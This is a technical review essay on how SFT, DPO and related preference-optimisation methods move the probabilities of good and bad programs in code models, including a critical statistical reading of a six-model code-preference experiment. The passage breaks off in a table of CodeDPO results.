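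Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in code. They trained Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, and tracked the log-probabilities of programs that differed in correctness and speed. SFT on correct solutions raised the log-probabilities of incorrect and slow programs along with those of good ones. They say this is why SFT's benefits level off.

Yin and colleagues give the opposite account. They trained three code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 2,500 examples covering correctness and efficiency, and every 100 updates they measured the log-probabilities of answers to 500 of those examples. They also tracked variants resembling the preferred or the dispreferred program for correctness, and programs faster and slower than the preferred one for efficiency. They describe SFT as steadily raising the probability of the preferred program and lowering the probabilities of all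 the others, because probabilities must sum to one.

That reasoning doesn't work for whole programs, because raising the probability of one program may lower the combined probability of all the others only slightly. In chat experiments in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024), SFT raised the average log-probability of preferred answers from −130 to −90. An answer at −90 still has a probability of only about $10^{-39}$, so the total probability of all other answers hardly changes, and any one of them can still become more likely.

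Yin and colleagues describe their results as consistent with Ren and Sutherland's, but Ren and Sutherland found that rejected answers became slightly more probable at first during SFT and then less probable. They trained models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 chat examples and measured probabilities every 25 updates. Rephrasings of the preferred answer and unrelated English sentences followed the same pattern. Only strings of scrambled words became less probable from the start.

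### How an update on one program moves another

Ren and Sutherland explain this by breaking the effect of a single update into three factors:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\; \mathcal{A}\; \mathcal{K}\; \mathcal{G}$$

The left side is the change in the model's prediction for one example after a training step on another, and $\eta$ is the step size. $\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between the model's prediction on the training example and the correct answer, so it shrinks as the model learns. $\mathcal{K}$ measures the similarity of the two examples by how much adjusting the parameters for one changes the network's output for the other. $\mathcal{A}$ accounts for the constraint that the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one.

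Handwritten digits provide a simple example. When a network is trained to label an image as a 4, it also becomes slightly more likely to label a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike. Its predictions for digits that don't resemble a 4 hardly change.

Two programs can be far more alike than a 4 and a 9. The correct database lookup and the wrong-column one, for example, differ only at `name` and `city`. Suppose that 20 tokens come before that point, and that the tokens after it keep their probabilities. Training on the correct program might then have these effects (the figures are invented):

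| | Before | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each of the 20 shared tokens | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Probability of `name` | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Probability of `city` | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Correct program, relative to the start | 1 | 3.9 | 11 |
| Wrong-column program, relative to the start | 1 | 1.5 | 0.34 |
| Correct program ÷ wrong-column program | 30 | 80 | 980 |

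Early in training, the wrong program becomes 1.5 times as probable as before, because it gains as much from the shared tokens as the correct program does, and this gain outweighs the drop in the probability of `city`. But the probabilities of the shared tokens can't rise above 1, while that of `city` can keep falling towards zero, so the drop eventually outweighs the gain. Throughout training, the correct program becomes more probable relative to the wrong one.

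So the conflicting reports could all be accurate. Yin and colleagues trained for several epochs (passes through the data) and probed examples from the training set itself, which gives the later fall time to outweigh any early rise. They also measured less often than Ren and Sutherland, so they could more easily have missed a brief early rise.

The similarity between the good and bad programs probably matters too. Zhang and colleagues sampled both from a single model, whereas Yin and colleagues chose the best and worst solutions to each problem from a pool written by humans and three models. Ren and Sutherland found that training on one ChatGPT answer strongly raised the probability of other ChatGPT answers, regardless of their meaning. If code models behave the same way, the probabilities of good and bad programs from one source would tend to rise together. These studies differ in too many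 ways to show which factor matters most.

A rise in the probability of bad programs doesn't by itself show that SFT fails to teach a preference. In the table, the wrong program becomes more probable even as the model gets better at ranking the two programs. Stronger evidence against SFT is that it can leave little gap between good and bad answers. Hong and colleagues found that rejected answers stayed about as probable as preferred ones, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that SFT struggled to separate correct programs from incorrect or slow ones.

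### Adding a penalty to SFT

Hong and colleagues' remedy is to keep SFT and add a small penalty based on the gap. Their method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), needs pairs of answers but no reference model and no separate SFT stage. It turns an answer's average log-probability per token back into a probability, $P$, and the odds of the answer are $P/(1-P)$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y^+ \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

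where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose $P$ is 0.6 for the preferred program and 0.5 for the dispreferred one. The odds are 1.5 and 1, and the penalty is 0.51. If training lifts them to 0.90 and 0.88, the SFT loss per token falls from 0.51 to 0.11, but the penalty rises to 0.60 because the odds are now closer together, at 9 and 7.3.

The penalty's effect grows during training because its gradient contains a factor of $1/(1-P)$. This happens even with $\lambda$ at 0.1, where the penalty looks negligible next to the SFT loss. Hong and colleagues used that value for one 7-billion-parameter model. In the example, the downward push on the dispreferred program starts at about 8% of the strength of SFT's upward push on the preferred one and reaches about 37%. The penalty is therefore weak while the model is learning the basic format and stronger once both programs are probable.

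On AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older model, Phi-2 won 48% of comparisons after SFT, 51% after SFT then DPO, and 72% after ORPO. Zhang and colleagues tracked code probabilities in the same base model, but its chat scores are weak evidence about its code.

### Where the probability goes under DPO

DPO pushes the probability of the dispreferred answer down much harder. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the gap between the two answers kept widening, as the loss requires, but the log-probability of both fell, as did that of every other answer they tracked. The lost probability went to the tokens that were already most likely. To show this, they summed the log-probabilities of the model's most probable token at each position of the preferred answer. The sum rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, a larger rise than SFT had produced for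 the preferred answers themselves.

They call this the squeezing effect. A model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. A training step that pushes one token down lowers its score and raises the score of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability:

$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \eta\,\pi_i \;\;\text{for every other token}, \qquad z_{y^-} \leftarrow z_{y^-} - \eta\,(1 - \pi_{y^-})$$

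Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $\pi_i$ is its probability. The most probable token gets the largest boost. With four possible tokens and $\eta$ at 1, a single step gives:

| | Before | After pushing down the rare token | After pushing down the top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Second token | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Third token | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Rare token | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

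Pushing down the rare token raised the top token's probability by 0.1. Almost all of that came from the other two tokens, because the rare token had almost no probability to lose. If the second token starts a good program, that program becomes less likely. Pushing down the top token instead raises the probability of all the others.

In a DPO pair, this can't happen at the first token where the two programs differ. The preceding text is the same for both programs, so the upward and downward pushes apply to the same set of scores, and the proportional boosts cancel out. This is why the preferred answer rose in the toy model with three answers. After that token, the preceding text differs, so the rest of the dispreferred program is only pushed down, and part of that push carries over to the preferred program because the two are similar.

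Yin and colleagues report the same pattern for code. DPO lowered the probability of every program they tracked, with the largest drops for the dispreferred programs and their close variants, while the probability of the model's top output rose. The preferred program became less probable even when SFT preceded DPO.

Yin and colleagues hypothesise that DPO helps a model find programs faster than those in its training data. Squeezing favours the outputs that are already most probable, so a faster program benefits only if it is already among them, as they acknowledge. They also tried a loss that combines SFT with DPO. It gave programs faster than the preferred ones a higher probability than SFT alone did, which supports their hypothesis better than the behaviour of plain DPO does.

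Squeezing is worst when the model already assigns the dispreferred answer a low probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, also traces the effect to such "easy negatives". On-policy data should reduce it, because a model's own mistakes are answers it was fairly likely to give. Bad programs from a much weaker model seem riskier. Yet *Olmo 3* used pairs with bad answers of this kind and still improved in code reasoning, so squeezing evidently doesn't always prevent gains.

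Ren and Sutherland tested another remedy, which was to run SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers before starting DPO. This made the rejected answers more probable, so DPO had more room to lower their probability. Before DPO, ChatGPT as a judge preferred the resulting model to an ordinary SFT model in only 47% of comparisons. After both models had four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the one first trained on both kinds of answer in 69% of comparisons, and Claude preferred it in 60%.

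Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of some answers. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and identifies tokens in failed answers that training should not penalise. Failed programs probably contain many such tokens, because one wrong token in 100 can make a program fail its tests.

### Likelihood displacement and near-identical programs

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred answer's probability. This fall is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers. With code, the probability could move from one correct program to another that differs only in its variable names, and the model would pass as many tests as before. But the probability can also move to much worse answers.

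In their smallest experiment, they used DPO to train a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never" when asked whether it agreed with a statement. Each answer was a single token. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Inside the network, DPO moves the model in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The two words share a negative meaning, so the subtraction removes much of it, and what remains can point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

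For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. At each position the network condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$, from which it computes the next token's probabilities. The score is

$$\text{CHES}_x(y^+, y^-) = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}},\; \sum_{k'} h_{x,\,y^-_{<k'}} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}} \Big\|^2$$

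The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Real embeddings have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If the embeddings of the preferred program add up to (4, 1) and those of the dispreferred program add up to (4, 0), the score is 16 − 17 = −1. If the dispreferred program is instead dissimilar, with a sum of (1, 4), the score is 8 − 17 = −9. If it is longer, with a sum of (8, 0), the score is 32 − 17 = 15. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability.

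On chat data, the CHES score predicted well how the probability of preferred answers would change. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a dataset by CHES, took groups of 512 from different parts of the ranking, and trained a model with DPO on each group. The higher the group's score, the more the probability of the preferred answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose.

The formula suggests why pairs of near-identical programs are at risk. Their embeddings add up to nearly the same total, so the score is close to zero. That is the highest value it can take when the two totals are equal in size. DPO then pushes nearly the same internal state up for one program and down for the other. Examples include the safe and injectable lookups, or a buggy function and its one-line fix.

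There are two reasons for caution. An earlier paper blamed displacement on pairs whose text differs in only a few places, but Razin and colleagues, who did not test code, found that ranking pairs by edit distance did not predict which ones caused it. The CHES score also simplifies the underlying theorem, which weights each pair of positions by how much the model still has to learn there. In near-identical programs, the model may already predict most of the shared tokens almost perfectly, which would make those weights small.

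In their most worrying experiment, they tried to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse more harmful requests, using pairs of the model's own answers, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so the model learned to prefer one refusal to another and became less likely to refuse at all. This happened even though the data was on-policy. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop, and it raised the refusal rate more than adding an SFT term to the loss did.

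The counterpart in code would be a pair of correct programs that differ only in speed or style. By analogy, training on such pairs could move probability from correct programs to incorrect ones, and a developer who checked only how the model ranked each pair would not notice.

### Whether models already represent the difference

If near-identical programs cause trouble because of their internal representations, it matters whether a model's hidden states separate good code from bad. Yan and Yao (2026) examined this for code security in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*. They sampled Python programs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and labeled each one safe or vulnerable using CodeQL, a tool that scans code for known weaknesses. They then matched safe and vulnerable answers to the same prompt, for five types of vulnerability.

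For each type, Yan and Yao trained a probe, a simple classifier whose only input is the network's internal activations, averaged over the program. On pairs held out from training, probes on the best layer reached 71% to 87% accuracy. The activations therefore carry information about security, even though they hadn't given the model any security training. This doesn't mean the model treats safe code as better, since the researchers supplied the labels and a probe might succeed by detecting a library call that tends to appear in vulnerable programs.

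The information also has little to do with what the model writes. Yan and Yao switched off attention heads (small components within each layer) one at a time and measured how much this changed the model's relative probability of safe and vulnerable programs. Among the 256 heads whose activations best revealed whether code was secure, a head's rank was almost uncorrelated with its effect. The most influential head for each vulnerability type ranked 64th or lower.

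They then tried steering, which changes a model's activations as it generates code, without changing its parameters. They took the average difference between activations on safe and vulnerable programs and added it at the influential heads. This often made the code safer but less correct, so their final method, DuoSteer, adds a second direction, computed from correct and incorrect safe programs. For comparison, they ran ordinary SFT on 5,000 programs that were both safe and correct.

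| Vulnerability type | Unmodified model: vulnerable / correct | After SFT | With DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% / 72.9% | 25.7% / 52.9% | 30.0% / 61.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% / 90.2% | 70.6% / 72.5% | 3.9% / 82.3% |
| Code injection | 51.0% / 25.5% | 47.1% / 2.0% | 37.2% / 27.5% |
| Skipped certificate checks | 5.9% / 41.2% | 19.6% / 51.0% | 7.8% / 60.8% |
| Unsafe loading of stored data | 64.7% / 58.8% | 23.5% / 45.1% | 0.0% / 94.1% |

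On average, DuoSteer cut the share of vulnerable programs by 26 percentage points and raised correctness by 7.5 points. SFT cut that share by less than 5 points and lowered correctness by 13 points. Steering worked best on unsafe data loading, where the vulnerable programs tend to contain the same mistake and need the same fix. It helped little with path traversal, where an attacker uses a crafted file name to reach files outside the intended folder.

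These figures somewhat overstate DuoSteer's benefit because Yan and Yao chose the steering strength for each vulnerability type on the same 51 to 70 questions they used for the evaluation. The combined gain in safety and correctness was statistically clear for only three of the five types. When they chose the settings on separate data, steering still beat the unmodified model on four of the five. Steering also improved the combined score on all five types in a second model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct.

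At least for some vulnerabilities, then, the model could already write safe code and only needed to be steered toward it. Yan and Yao found the steering direction by comparing safe programs with vulnerable ones, whereas they trained their SFT model only on good programs. Comparing the two methods doesn't isolate the value of negative examples, because steering and SFT also differ in how they change the model.

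## One experiment across six code preferences

An experiment by Yin and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of negative examples. They built a set of program pairs for each of six code preferences, then used each set to train six models in three ways: SFT on the preferred programs alone, DPO on the pairs, and SFT followed by DPO. The models have 1 to 7 billion parameters: Llama 3.2 1B, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and 6.7B, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B and 7B, and Magicoder 6.7B.

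### How they built the pairs

The problems come from APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems from sites such as Codeforces, with tests and human solutions. Yin and colleagues set aside 500 problems for evaluation and built pairs from 4,500 others. For each problem, they combined the human solutions with ten programs from each of three larger code models and ran them all against the tests. In total, 120,833 programs passed.

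| Preference | Preferred program | Dispreferred program | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Best test score | Worst test score among programs that compile | 3,868 |
| Security | No vulnerability | Inserted vulnerability | 3,145 |
| Code smell | No smell found by the Pylint tool | One or more smells | 9,077 |
| Efficiency | Fewest processor instructions | Most processor instructions | 3,358 |
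| Complexity | Fewest paths through the code | Most paths through the code | 3,392 |
| Conciseness | Fewest tokens | Most tokens | 3,349 |

For correctness, they scored the programs and the tests together over five rounds, so that programs earn more for passing tests that others fail:

$$s \leftarrow d\,P\,t + (1-d)\,s, \qquad t \leftarrow d\,F^{\top} s + (1-d)\,t$$

Here $s$ holds the programs' scores and $t$ the tests' scores, all starting at 1. $P$ has a 1 wherever a program passes a test, $F$ has a 1 wherever it fails, and $d$ is a number between 0 and 1. Both updates use the scores from the previous round. Suppose program A passes three tests, B passes the first two, C passes only the first, and $d$ is 0.5. After one round, with the scores rescaled to average 1, the programs score 1.33, 1.00 and 0.67, and the tests score 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. In the next round, passing the hardest test counts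 three times as much as passing the easiest.

However the tests are weighted, a program that passes all of them gets the top score and one that passes none gets the bottom score. The weighting therefore mostly affects which faulty program becomes the dispreferred one. If any programs failed every test, one of them is paired with a working program.

For preferences other than correctness, the researchers discarded failing programs before choosing pairs. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the experiment, says they did this for correctness too, which would have left DPO with no incorrect programs to learn from. The 2026 paper reports the same results but says they kept failing programs for correctness.

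APPS problems rarely involve anything an attacker could exploit, so the researchers used a technique from an earlier project, ProSec, to insert vulnerabilities into solutions. They measured efficiency by counting processor instructions instead of seconds, because other activity on a computer affects timing. They measured complexity with Radon, which calculates cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code. A function with no branches scores 1, and one with a single `if` scores 2.

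### Two kinds of score

Each trained model wrote five programs for each of the 500 test problems. Correctness is measured by pass@5, the share of problems for which at least one of the five programs passes all tests. Efficient@5 also requires that program to run fewer instructions than the solution supplied with APPS. Simple@5 and Concise@5 make the same comparison for complexity and length, and Clean@5 requires a passing program with no code smells. Because the models wrote exactly five programs per problem, each problem either counts or doesn't, so one problem changes a score by 0.2 percentage points.

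The other kind of score is a rate, the share of passing programs that also meet the preference. It doesn't depend on how many programs pass. After SFT followed by DPO, for example, Llama 1B had a conciseness rate of 100%, but it wrote a correct and concise program for only 3.8% of problems. For security, the researchers used a separate benchmark and reported only the security rate.

### What SFT achieved without negative examples

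Yin and colleagues expect SFT to be enough for correctness, security and code smell, and SFT followed by DPO to do best for efficiency, complexity and conciseness.

The table gives averages calculated from the six models' results. The last column counts the models that scored higher with SFT followed by DPO than with SFT alone.

| Measure | Original | SFT | DPO | SFT then DPO | Models improved by adding DPO |
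|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@5 | 12.3% | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.0% | 0 of 6 |
| Security rate | 73.0% | 86.8% | 74.6% | 87.0% | 3 of 6 |
| Clean@5 | 10.8% | 14.5% | 11.5% | 13.6% | 0 of 6 |
| Clean rate | 81.4% | 93.4% | 81.4% | 92.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Efficient@5 | 10.5% | 12.8% | 10.9% | 12.5% | 4 of 6 |
| Efficiency rate | 69.9% | 83.6% | 77.3% | 86.2% | 5 of 6 |
| Simple@5 | 4.8% | 15.1% | 9.3% | 14.1% | 1 of 6 |
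| Simplicity rate | 29.1% | 97.8% | 55.6% | 98.1% | 3 of 6 |
| Concise@5 | 8.0% | 11.6% | 9.1% | 12.0% | 4 of 6 |
| Conciseness rate | 47.3% | 92.6% | 52.1% | 96.0% | 6 of 6 |

SFT raised the average on every measure, often by a lot. Qwen 7B, the strongest of the six models, had a pass@5 of 20.8% before training, 27.0% after SFT, 25.4% after DPO and 25.8% after SFT then DPO. Its security rates, in the same order, were 70.2%, 86.8%, 71.9% and 86.4%.

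So good examples alone strongly changed what the models wrote. None of these scores tests whether a model can rank or judge two programs, so the results don't show that the models learned to tell good code from bad. For efficiency, complexity and conciseness, the researchers had also already compared solutions to choose the examples, each of which was the best of about 27 passing solutions on average. They did not run SFT on randomly chosen passing programs, which would have shown how much that selection mattered.

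On average, DPO alone did worse than SFT on every measure. The data may partly explain this. People and larger models wrote the programs in the pairs, so the trained models may rarely write programs like many of the dispreferred ones, which would worsen the squeezing effect. Results also depend on the learning rate and on $\beta$, and the paper reports neither.

### Whether DPO adds anything after SFT

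The results mostly support the prediction for correctness, security and smell. Adding DPO to SFT lowered pass@5 and Clean@5 in eleven of twelve comparisons, by up to 2.4 points, and left the score unchanged in the other. On security, it helped three models and hurt three, by less than a point each time. For the five most common vulnerability types in the benchmark, Qwen 7B wrote 1,241 secure programs out of 1,415 both with and without DPO. Adding DPO helped fairly consistently against only one type, weak hash functions, where five of the six models wrote 8 to 13 more secure programs out of 275.

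The results support the prediction less well for efficiency, complexity and conciseness. On Efficient@5, adding DPO after SFT raised the scores of four models, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 points, which is one or two problems out of 500. It lowered the score by 0.2 points on Llama 1B and by 2.6 on Magicoder. On Simple@5, SFT alone did better on five of the six models. On Concise@5, adding DPO raised the scores of four models by 0.4 to 1.2 points and lowered the other two by 0.2. Overall, adding DPO helped in nine of these 18 comparisons and hurt in the other nine. Kadam also compared SFT with DPO and found that, on both efficiency and maintainability, each did better in some settings.

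The rates support the prediction more strongly. Adding DPO raised the efficiency rate on five models and the conciseness rate on all six. After SFT, the simplicity rate was already too close to 100% to rise much.

A model's efficiency rate can rise because it writes faster programs for the same problems or because it stops solving problems where fast programs are hard to write. Magicoder's efficiency rate rose by 1.6 points while its Efficient@5 fell by 2.6. Some rates also come from very few programs. Llama 1B's efficiency rate rose from 85.7% to 93.8%, but this could be a change from 18 of 21 programs to 15 of 16.

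Yin and colleagues also compared the four versions of each model on only the problems that all four had solved, so differences in which problems each version solved couldn't affect the result. For each problem, they picked one passing program from each version at random, then counted how often each version had the best one. SFT then DPO had the most wins for efficiency, complexity and conciseness. This is the strongest evidence for their prediction. It suggests that adding DPO makes programs faster, simpler or shorter on problems the model can already solve, even though it doesn't reliably increase the number of problems with a correct and preferred solution.

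The results don't settle whether this comes from exploring beyond the training examples, as Yin and colleagues argue. A program counts as efficient if it runs faster than the APPS solution, which may be much slower than those examples. SFT then DPO also trained for much longer than SFT alone, 344 minutes against 122 for correctness, and the researchers didn't test whether longer SFT would have helped.

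### How much could be chance

Yin and colleagues give no margins of error, but it is possible to estimate them. If the 500 test problems are a random sample of all the problems a user might pose, then a model that solves a share $p$ of them has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{500}}$$

On Efficient@5, Qwen 7B scored 18.4% with SFT and 18.8% with SFT then DPO, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{1.7^2 + 1.7^2}$, or about 2.5 points. The 0.4-point difference is within the 95% margin of about 4.8 points either way. By the same calculation, the 6.2-point gain in pass@5 from SFT is about 2.3 standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

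Treating the scores as independent wastes information, because both versions attempted the same problems. Problems that are easy for both or too hard for both don't show which version is better. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends a paired test, which uses the difference between the two versions' scores on each problem. If only the first version solves $b$ of the problems and only the second solves $c$, the standard error of the difference is roughly $\sqrt{b+c}/500$.

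Magicoder's loss of 2.6 points on Efficient@5, or 13 problems, looks like noise against the unpaired standard error of 2.5 points. But if the two versions differed on only 43 problems, with SFT ahead on 28 and SFT then DPO ahead on 15, the paired standard error would be 1.3 points and the loss would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Pairing can't show that the smallest differences are more than chance, though. A two-problem gain is most convincing if the versions differ on exactly two problems and SFT then DPO wins both. But if each version were equally likely to win each of those problems, the same version would win both half the time, so even that result could easily be chance.

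Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured paired errors for many model pairs. As a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score, which here would be 1.7 points. The error may be smaller for two versions of the same model. One of Wang's examples compares two training runs from the same starting point on a benchmark of 500 software tasks. An unpaired comparison couldn't separate them, while a paired one put the difference at 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each run's results over five successive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

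Yin and colleagues could similarly have reduced the noise by averaging over the five programs for each problem. Efficient@5 scores a problem the same whether one or all five of its programs are efficient, so it discards much of the information in the models' answers.

Making more comparisons also raises the chance of finding a false difference. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs at the usual 5% level produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. Yin and colleagues also compare four versions of each model, and they repeat the comparison for six models and six preferences.

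Consistency across models is better evidence than any single small difference. If adding DPO had no effect on the conciseness rate and the models' results were independent, the rate would still be higher with DPO on all six models about 1.6% of the time. The same reasoning applies to SFT's six wins out of six on Clean@5. But the results aren't fully independent, because the models all used the same training pairs and test problems.

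### A loss that moves from SFT to DPO

Yin and colleagues call their combined loss adaptive preference optimisation (APO). It needs only one training run and is a weighted average of the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}, \qquad \alpha = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t})\right)$$

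where $T$ is the number of tokens in the preferred program. The weight $\alpha$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to those tokens. If the mean is 0.3, DPO has a weight of 30% and SFT has 70%. As the preferred program becomes more probable, the weight shifts towards DPO.

The researchers say that training therefore begins almost entirely as SFT. That may not be true for code, where many tokens are easy to predict. If each token of a 100-token program has a probability of 0.9, $\alpha$ is 0.9 from the first update. SFT could still have a large influence, because its loss summed over the tokens is 10.5, while the DPO loss starts at 0.69.

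APO's results are more mixed than the paper's abstract claims when it states that APO "consistently matches or surpasses" both SFT and SFT followed by DPO. APO scored below SFT on Clean@5 for all six models, by 0.2 to 3.6 points. On pass@5, it scored below SFT for four models and tied for the other two. It scored higher than SFT followed by DPO in 14 of 18 comparisons on Efficient@5, Simple@5 and Concise@5. Three of APO's Efficient@5 scores (3.1%, 6.9% and 21.9%) must contain some error, because with 500 problems every score should be a multiple of 0.2%. The paper highlights the 21.9%, which is Magicoder's score, as a gain over the 18.4% from SFT followed by DPO.

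APO's clearest advantage over SFT followed by DPO is speed. APO took 219 minutes to train for correctness and 555 minutes for smell, while SFT followed by DPO took 344 and 895. Plain SFT was still much faster, at 122 and 116 minutes, and used less graphics memory, with an average of 76 gigabytes compared with 101 for APO.

### Whether engineers agree with the measurements

Cyclomatic complexity and token counts are only stand-ins for what a person would call simple or concise. To check them, Yin and colleagues had ten software engineers, each with at least five years' experience, compare 702 passing programs from the trained models with the APPS solutions to the same problems. Working in pairs, the engineers judged whether each program was less complex, or more concise, than the APPS solution. The two engineers in a pair usually agreed even before discussing their differences (Cohen's kappa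 was 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The engineers' verdicts matched the automatic measurements for 94.6% of programs on complexity and 96.0% on conciseness. High agreement was easy to reach because the engineers judged 90.1% of the programs less complex and 86.2% more concise. Always answering "better" would have matched their verdicts that often. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of about 0.68 for complexity and 0.83 for conciseness.

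The complexity measure is least reliable on programs that aren't improvements, where reliability matters most. The published percentages imply that the engineers judged 35 of the 355 programs in the complexity sample to be no simpler than the APPS solution, and that Radon scored 11 of those 35 as simpler.

The engineers also compared programs only with the APPS solutions, so their judgments don't show whether people can see the much smaller differences between SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO. They didn't say which program they would rather work with either, and a person can agree that a program is more concise but still find it harder to read.

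### Extreme pairs and short problems

Yin and colleagues chose the best and worst programs for each problem, which produced much wider gaps than most choices developers face. The dispreferred programs ran about nine times as many instructions on average as the preferred ones in the efficiency pairs, and contained 756 tokens compared with 114 in the conciseness pairs.

The researchers also tried pairs taken from the 10th and 90th percentiles. Results fell by an average of 3.1% for SFT followed by DPO and 2.5% for APO. The researchers suggest that smaller gaps make it harder for the model to explore better solutions. But this change also replaced each preferred program with a slightly worse one, which could lower SFT's results too. The researchers give no SFT figure for comparison.

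The models may have learned partly to write everything as one script without functions, an unintended effect of training on the complexity pairs. The preferred programs have an average complexity of 0.55, but Radon normally gives each function, method or class a score of at least 1. This suggests that at least 45% of the preferred programs had no function or class for Radon to score. Leaving out functions does no harm in a competition program, which reads some input, prints an answer and is never used again, but it would make code in a large project harder to test and reuse.

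Inserted vulnerabilities raise a similar concern, since they may be more uniform than the mistakes programmers make by accident. SFT's gains carried over to a separate security benchmark, which suggests that the models learned more than how to avoid the inserted patterns. But the researchers don't report whether the programs for that benchmark worked. A model could raise its security rate by writing code that does less, and the code from Yan and Yao's SFT model did become less correct.

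SFT may have had an advantage because the models were weak. Even the best solved only 27% of the test problems in five attempts, so they had plenty to learn from correct solutions. A stronger model has less to gain from imitation. In *Olmo 3*, for example, further SFT lowered scores while DPO raised them.

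## Correctness: what counts as a negative example, and how much it adds

Adding DPO after SFT did not make any of the six models in Yin and colleagues' experiment better at writing correct programs. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found the opposite with CodeDPO, which trains on pairs of programs that differ in correctness or speed. Other experiments on correctness help explain the conflict by showing that what negative examples add depends on how developers choose them and on who wrote the positive ones.

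### Letting programs and tests check each other

Most programming tasks come without tests, so developers need another way to decide which programs are bad. Zhang and colleagues had one model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, write the tasks, along with 15 programs and 15 tests for each. Some of these tests are wrong, so a correct program can fail one.

CodeDPO therefore scores the programs and tests together. Every score starts at 1. In each round, a test gains from the programs that pass it, and then a program gains from the tests it passes:

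$$t \leftarrow (1-d)\,t + d\,P^{\top} s, \qquad s \leftarrow (1-d)\,s + d\,P\,t$$

Here $s$ holds the programs' scores, $t$ holds the tests' scores, $P$ has a 1 wherever a program passes a test, and $d$ is a number between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, $d$ is 0.5. Program A passes tests 1 and 2, B passes only test 1, and C passes only test 3. Two programs pass test 1, so its score rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, while the other tests stay at 1. Program A's score then becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (1.5 + 1) = 1.75.

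| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1 | 1.75 | 2.6875 |
| Program B | 1 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Program C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(The formula as printed in the paper uses the previous round's scores for both updates, which would give A only 1.5 after one round. The example follows the paper's code, which updates the tests first.)

B and C each pass one test, but B ranks higher because A also passes B's test. Yin and colleagues' scoring instead gives more weight to tests that programs fail. Their tests came with the problems, so a hard test was informative. When a model writes its own tests, one that almost every program fails may be wrong. But if agreement is rewarded, programs with the same mistake can raise each other's scores, which is a real possibility when one model has written all the programs and tests.

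On HumanEval, where proper tests exist, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with actual correctness, compared with 0.77 for counting passed tests and 0.61 for checking only whether a program passed every generated test. Zhang and colleagues paired high-scoring programs with low-scoring ones and dropped pairs with nearly equal scores. This left 93,000 pairs for correctness and 21,000 for speed, at a total cost of about $80.

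### How much the bad programs added

Zhang and colleagues then used several methods to train three base models, which had no earlier instruction tuning. For SFT, they used only the best program for each task. The table gives the share of HumanEval problems each model solved with one answer.

| | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Phi-2 2.7B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.5% | 48.8% | 47.6% |
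| SFT on the best programs | 39.0% | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| KTO | 40.9% | 54.9% | 54.9% |
| DPO | 42.1% | 57.3% | 59.8% |
| DPO on randomly chosen pairs | 21.3% | 22.6% | not reported |

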